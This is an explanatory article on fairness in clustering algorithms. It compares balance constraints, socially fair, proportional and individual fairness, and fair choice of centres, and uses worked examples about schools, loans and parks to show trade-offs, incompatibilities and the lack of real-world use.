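Cheng and colleagues defend the constraint by pointing out that a loan approval system may place members of a minority group in a high-risk cluster even when the overall clustering cost is low. If that cluster contains only one colour and the bank refuses everyone in it, the clustering has excluded those applicants as a group. Cheng and colleagues see the same danger in hiring, school assignment and the allocation of resources.

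Balance limits how far the women's approval rate can fall below the men's, whichever clusters the bank later approves. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and every cluster has a balance of at least 0.6. Any combination of these clusters also has a balance of at least 0.6, so if the bank approves whole clusters, it approves at least 0.6 women for every man. The women's approval rate is therefore at least 0.6 × 600/400 = 0.9 times the men's.

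The men have a weaker guarantee. A small cluster with five women for every three men would also be allowed, and if the bank approved only that cluster, the men's approval rate would be 40% of the women's. Neither guarantee holds if the bank picks individual applicants from within clusters.

Bercea and colleagues also object that parity can be an illusion. Someone who wants a school mostly for boys could assign it equal numbers of boys and girls, but choose girls who are very unlikely to attend. If 100 of each are assigned and 90 boys but only 15 girls enrol, the balance falls from 1 to 0.17. A fairlet algorithm would accept the assignment because it measures balance only among the students assigned.

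Bercea and colleagues offer no technical remedy and instead assume that the user wants a truly fair result. They mention equal opportunity, a criterion from research on yes-or-no decisions, but it needs training data with known correct answers. They also doubt that it would settle what counts as discrimination. A city could compare enrolment with the assignment, but only after the school year had begun.

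### Who has to travel

Suppose ten red children live at one end of a two-kilometre road, ten blue children live at the other end, and the city builds one school. All twenty attend it, so its balance is 1 wherever it stands. If the school is at the red end, the red children have no distance to travel and the blue children travel two kilometres each. If it is at the midpoint, every child travels one kilometre.

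The k-median objective is the same at all of these sites. A red child and a blue child together always travel two kilometres, so the total is 20 kilometres at every point on the road. The k-means objective is lowest at the midpoint, where it is 20, compared with 40 at either end.

Some fairlet methods favour one group by design. Böhm and colleagues take all representatives from a single colour, and Arutyunova and colleagues take all centres from the rarest colour. If only the red children's locations can be centres, the school has to be at the red end.

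A group can also be worse off because its members differ more from one another. Suppose ten reds are at 0 on a line, five blues are at −1 and five more at 1, and there is a single centre. The blues' average distance from the centre is one unit wherever it lies between −1 and 1. The best centre is at 0, where the reds' distance is zero. Moving it would narrow the gap only by making the reds worse off.

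Balance can also separate identical people. If the city builds a school at each end of the road and requires a balance of 1, at least ten children have to cross to the far school. The city might send five of the ten red children and five of the ten blue children. All ten red children live in the same place, and the constraint doesn't determine which five of them cross.

### Is mixing worth the distance?

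These problems are central to *Fair Clustering*, a critical review (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024; in conference proceedings, 2025). It treats a person's welfare as depending on both their distance from the assigned centre and the outcome attached to their cluster. Where red and blue neighbourhoods are far apart, balanced schools may require such long journeys that both groups end up worse off.

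The review's main example has two districts with equal numbers of pupils from each group. In kilometres, each pupil's welfare is

3 − distance to school + 3 × balance of the school

A balanced school is at least seven kilometres away in the first district and at most two kilometres away in the second. Single-colour schools are one kilometre away in both.

| Policy | Welfare in the first district | Welfare in the second district | Average |
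| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced schools everywhere | at most −1 | at most 5 | at most 2 |
| Single-colour schools everywhere | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Balanced schools only in the second district | 2 | at least 4 | at least 3 |

The conclusion depends on the weight of 3 for balance, which the researchers chose for the example. Mixing students in the first district could be worthwhile only if that weight were above 6. Someone who thinks segregated schools do lasting harm might well choose such a weight. But the example shows that a rule with no term for distance treats an improvement in balance the same whether it adds a little distance or a great deal.

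A partial answer is to loosen the rule. Mantuano and colleagues set the target balance to (1 − λ) times the balance of the dataset, where the user chooses a tolerance λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, a dataset with a balance of 0.9 has a target of 0.72. The user can see how the clustering cost changes with the target. However, the same tolerance applies to every cluster, so the user can't require mixing in one district and waive it in the other.

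Dickerson and colleagues also object that researchers almost always report the price of fairness as the increase in cost for the whole dataset, and almost never for each group separately. The review gives an example of two balanced clusterings with nearly equal cost, where the red points are assigned to distant centres in one and the blue points in the other. The low prices that Mantuano and colleagues found on census data, such as 0.02% for one fair clustering, therefore don't show that the groups shared the burden equally. Reporting the average distance for each colour would be easy and would partly meet this objection.

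### What happens after the clustering

When clustering is used to assign students to schools, the clusters are the final product, but in data analysis they are often an early step. Later steps may depend on the members of a cluster being similar, which balancing the clusters can prevent.

A common way to find anomalies is to flag points far from their cluster's centre. In an example from the review, a small blue group lies far from everyone else. A clustering that ignores colour gives the group its own centre, so every point is close to its centre. In an optimal balanced clustering, the blue points are far from their centre, while the other points are close to theirs. A bank that used this distance to look for fraud would then flag the blue applicants only because it had balanced the clusters to treat them fairly.

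Another common practice is to fit a simple prediction rule to each cluster. The review describes a dataset in which a straight line is enough to separate positive from negative cases within each of three colour-blind clusters. The balanced clusters combine people who need different lines, so no single line works well.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that differences between groups can be informative in medicine, and that forcing the groups into the same clusters might hide those differences. A hospital that wanted to find types of patient would therefore have good reason not to balance its records. Chierichetti and colleagues and Backurs and colleagues both balanced diabetes records by sex, but only to test their algorithms.

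These objections are mostly about using one clustering for two purposes. An analyst can use a colour-blind clustering to study the data and a balanced one to allocate places. Dickerson and colleagues suggest colour-blind clustering for anomaly detection. Even with separate clusterings, a sequence of steps that are each fair may still produce an unfair result.

### Making the worst-off group better off

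Other definitions of fairness protect people's distance to their centre directly. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, proposed minimising the average cost for the group that fares worst:

maxᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) · Σ d(x, c(x))²

Here Pᵢ is the set of points of colour i, and the sum is over the points x in Pᵢ. Without the square, this is socially fair k-median. On the road with one school, it selects the midpoint, where both groups have an average of 1.

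The researchers first measured how unequal ordinary k-means is. On the 1994 census data, the average squared distance from a person's record to its cluster center was up to 15% higher for women than for men, and up to four times higher for Asian and Pacific Islander people than for white people. On a set of credit records, it was up to 12% higher for people with less education.

Fair-Lloyd still assigns every point to its nearest centre, but changes where the centres go. With two groups, the best centre for a cluster always lies on the line between the average of its reds and the average of its blues. A single parameter sets the positions of all the centres on these lines, and the algorithm searches for the value at which the two groups' average costs are equal. If there is no such value, it puts each centre at the average of the worse-off group's points in that cluster.

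Fair-Lloyd gave men and women the same average cost on the census data, and did the same for people with more and less education on the credit data. The overall k-means cost rose by at most 2.2% on the census data and 0.3% on the credit data, but the clusters weren't balanced. When Ghadiri and colleagues ran a fairlet program on the same two datasets, the groups' average costs remained unequal. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) also reports that methods designed for balance, like ordinary ones, have higher costs for certain protected groups.

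Socially fair clustering has the opposite weakness. A school at each end of the road puts every child at a distance of 0, which is perfect by this standard, but it also segregates the two groups completely. If one school is much better than the other, only one group benefits.

### Entitlement by numbers

Proportional fairness doesn't use colours. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, start from the idea that if n people share k centres, any n/k of them deserve one centre. A set of centres is proportional if there are no possible centre y and group of at least n/k people such that

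d(x, y) < d(x, c(x)) for every person x in the group

In their example, a city plans to build three parks for two dense neighbourhoods that lie close together and a large, distant suburb. Each area has a third of the population. The k-median solution puts two parks in the suburb, where distances are long, and makes the two dense neighbourhoods share one. Either neighbourhood could object, since it has enough residents to deserve a park and all of them would be closer to one of their own. If race varies by neighbourhood, this rule can protect a racial group without anyone recording race.

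Sometimes every solution leaves a group with a valid objection. Suppose three people each have distances of 1, 2 and 4 to three possible sites, and each site is one person's closest, another's second closest and the third's furthest. Far away, three more people face the same choice among three other sites. The city can open only three sites in total, so at least one of the two areas gets at most one. Whichever site that is, two of the three people there, who make up a third of the whole population, could halve their distances by switching to the same alternative.

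Researchers therefore allow objections only from groups whose members would all reduce their distance to a centre by more than some factor. Chen and colleagues gave a greedy algorithm that achieves a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The algorithm grows a circle around every possible centre at the same speed and opens a centre when its circle contains n/k people not yet served.

Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, proved that a factor of 2 is always achievable when a centre may be placed at any person's location, and this is the best possible. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated the proof, which the researchers rewrote. If centres have to come from a separate list, no factor below 2.1508 is always achievable.

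### Fairness to each person

Jung, Kannan and Lutz proposed a guarantee for individuals in 2019. A person's neighbourhood radius, NR(x), is the radius of the smallest circle around x that contains at least n/k people. A clustering is α-fair if

d(x, c(x)) ≤ α · NR(x) for every person x

People in crowded areas are therefore entitled to a closer centre than people in remote ones. According to Dickerson and colleagues, Kellerhals and Peters showed that any algorithm approximating this guarantee also approximates proportional fairness, and vice versa.

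Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) instead compare each person with a set of similar people, and require that nobody's distance to their centre be more than α times the smallest such distance in that set. This can have odd results. Suppose two similar people live next door to each other, another such pair lives far away, a fifth person lives halfway between the pairs, and centres have to be at people's homes. If the home of someone in a pair becomes a centre, that person's distance is 0, so their neighbour's distance would have to be 0 as well. The only allowed centre is the fifth person's home, so all five end up in one cluster.

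### Who represents the cluster

Centres often serve as representatives, as when a committee consists of one person from each cluster. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern therefore studied fair choice of centres in 2019. In a common form of this rule, the set of centres S has to satisfy

Lᵢ ≤ |S ∩ Pᵢ| ≤ Uᵢ for every colour i

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are limits on the number of centres of that colour.

Neither this rule nor balance implies the other. A balanced clustering may have only red centres, which can happen when a fairlet method takes its representatives from one colour. Diverse centres may also have single-colour clusters around them. Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, argue for using both together. For example, balanced voting districts can make gerrymandering harder, but they lose much of their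 effect if all the representatives come from one group and act in its interest.

### Which aims conflict

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) proved in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* that balance can be incompatible with the three distance-based aims in this table, but not with fair choice of centres.

| Aim | What it limits | Needs protected attributes | Can be incompatible with balance |
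| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socially fair clustering | average cost for the worst-off group | yes | yes, for any k of at least 2 |
| Neighbourhood fairness | each person's distance | no | yes, for any k of at least 2 |
| Proportional fairness | joint objections by n/k people | no | yes, for any k of at least 5 |
| Fair choice of centres | number of centres of each colour | yes | no, if a small violation of balance is allowed |

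The road with two schools shows the first two conflicts. Ten children live at each end, so n/k = 10 and everyone's neighbourhood radius is 0. Any finite α therefore requires that nobody travel. The best socially fair cost is also 0, so staying within any finite multiple of it requires the same. But a balance of 1 makes ten children travel two kilometres. Letting each cluster miss its colour target by up to four children doesn't remove the conflicts, because a school with at least ten pupils would still need at least one child of each colour.

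In the proof for proportional fairness, half the people are blue and live on one side of a large gap, and the other half are red and live on the other side. The centres on one of the two sides must serve at least half of the population. Suppose it is the blue side. Balance requires half of the people served by those centres to be red, so they include at least a quarter of the population. With five or more clusters, that is more than n/k people, so these reds are entitled to a centre of their own, and they would all be much closer to one on the red side.

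These are worst cases, in which the groups live completely apart. When the groups live side by side, one clustering may satisfy several aims. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge in their later review that such results could be too pessimistic for real data.

Balance is compatible with a fair choice of centres because every balanced cluster contains every colour and can supply a centre of any colour. If more centres are needed, the 2023 method splits a cluster among several of its members and divides each colour as evenly as possible. For k-center, every new centre is within the old radius R of the old centre, so no point is more than 2R from its new centre. The objective therefore at most doubles, with an additive violation of at most 2. Starting with diverse centres and then adding balance can increase the objective without limit.

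According to the review, researchers have introduced at least seven definitions of fair clustering with little regard for how they fit together. Funk and colleagues have since made progress on these two. They combine a set of diverse centres with a fractional balanced clustering, then reroute the assignments so that every centre keeps some points. This gives an approximation ratio of 4 for k-center, down from 8, and the first constant ratios in polynomial time for k-median (10.081) and k-means (about 325). The additive violation is at most 2. No such method can exist for the distance-based aims in general, so a city has to decide which of those aims matters more.

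### Knowing everyone's group

A bank must know the protected attribute of every applicant to build fairlets. Dickerson and colleagues warn that privacy and data-minimisation rules may restrict collecting this data, especially for public services. A school or hospital might add random noise to protect privacy, but noise distorts the results more when the dataset is small. Proportional and neighbourhood fairness avoid this problem because they use only the distances between points.

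If the bank has to guess the attribute from names or addresses, some labels will be wrong. Suppose a cluster has ten people labelled red and ten labelled blue, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The errors tend to cancel, so the expected true counts are still ten and ten. But if three of the blue labels are wrong and all the red ones are right, the true counts are 13 and 7, and the balance falls to 0.54. Errors that mostly go in one direction distort the balance more than random ones, and they are likely if the guess depends on where people live.

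In 2020, Esmaeili and colleagues proposed a method for uncertain labels that uses each person's probability of belonging to each group to balance the expected counts. The review calls this a weak guarantee based on a strong assumption, because someone has to know all the probabilities. If a cluster has four people who each have an independent 50% chance of being red, its expected counts are perfectly balanced, but there is a one in eight chance that all four have the same colour. In large clusters, the actual counts are usually much closer to the expected ones. Duppala, Luque and colleagues also studied uncertain group membership in their 2025 paper, *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets*.

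### Evidence of real use

Most of the evidence comes from benchmark datasets, where no applicant gained or lost anything. Mantuano and colleagues list uses such as lending and college admissions, but these are uses of clustering in general, not of balanced clustering.

Dickerson and colleagues consider the lack of demonstrated applications a weakness of the field. They note that some standard datasets are around two decades old, and that papers seldom explain why a dataset needs clustering or which attributes should count towards distance. Researchers also tend to try a range of values for k, though a real application would usually have a reason for a particular one. They argue that a convincing test would start with a documented case of unfair treatment and show that fair clustering improves it.

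One study in the review comes close. In 2023, Abbasi and colleagues used fair clustering methods to address racial disparities in access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina. Access depends on how far voters have to travel, which balance doesn't limit, so the study is stronger support for fair clustering than for balanced clusters.

Some applications don't involve protected groups of people. Mantuano and colleagues cite four papers from 2022 on the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. In their own water treatment tests, they balanced normal readings with attack readings. That may be useful for engineers, but it isn't evidence that balance protects anyone from discrimination.
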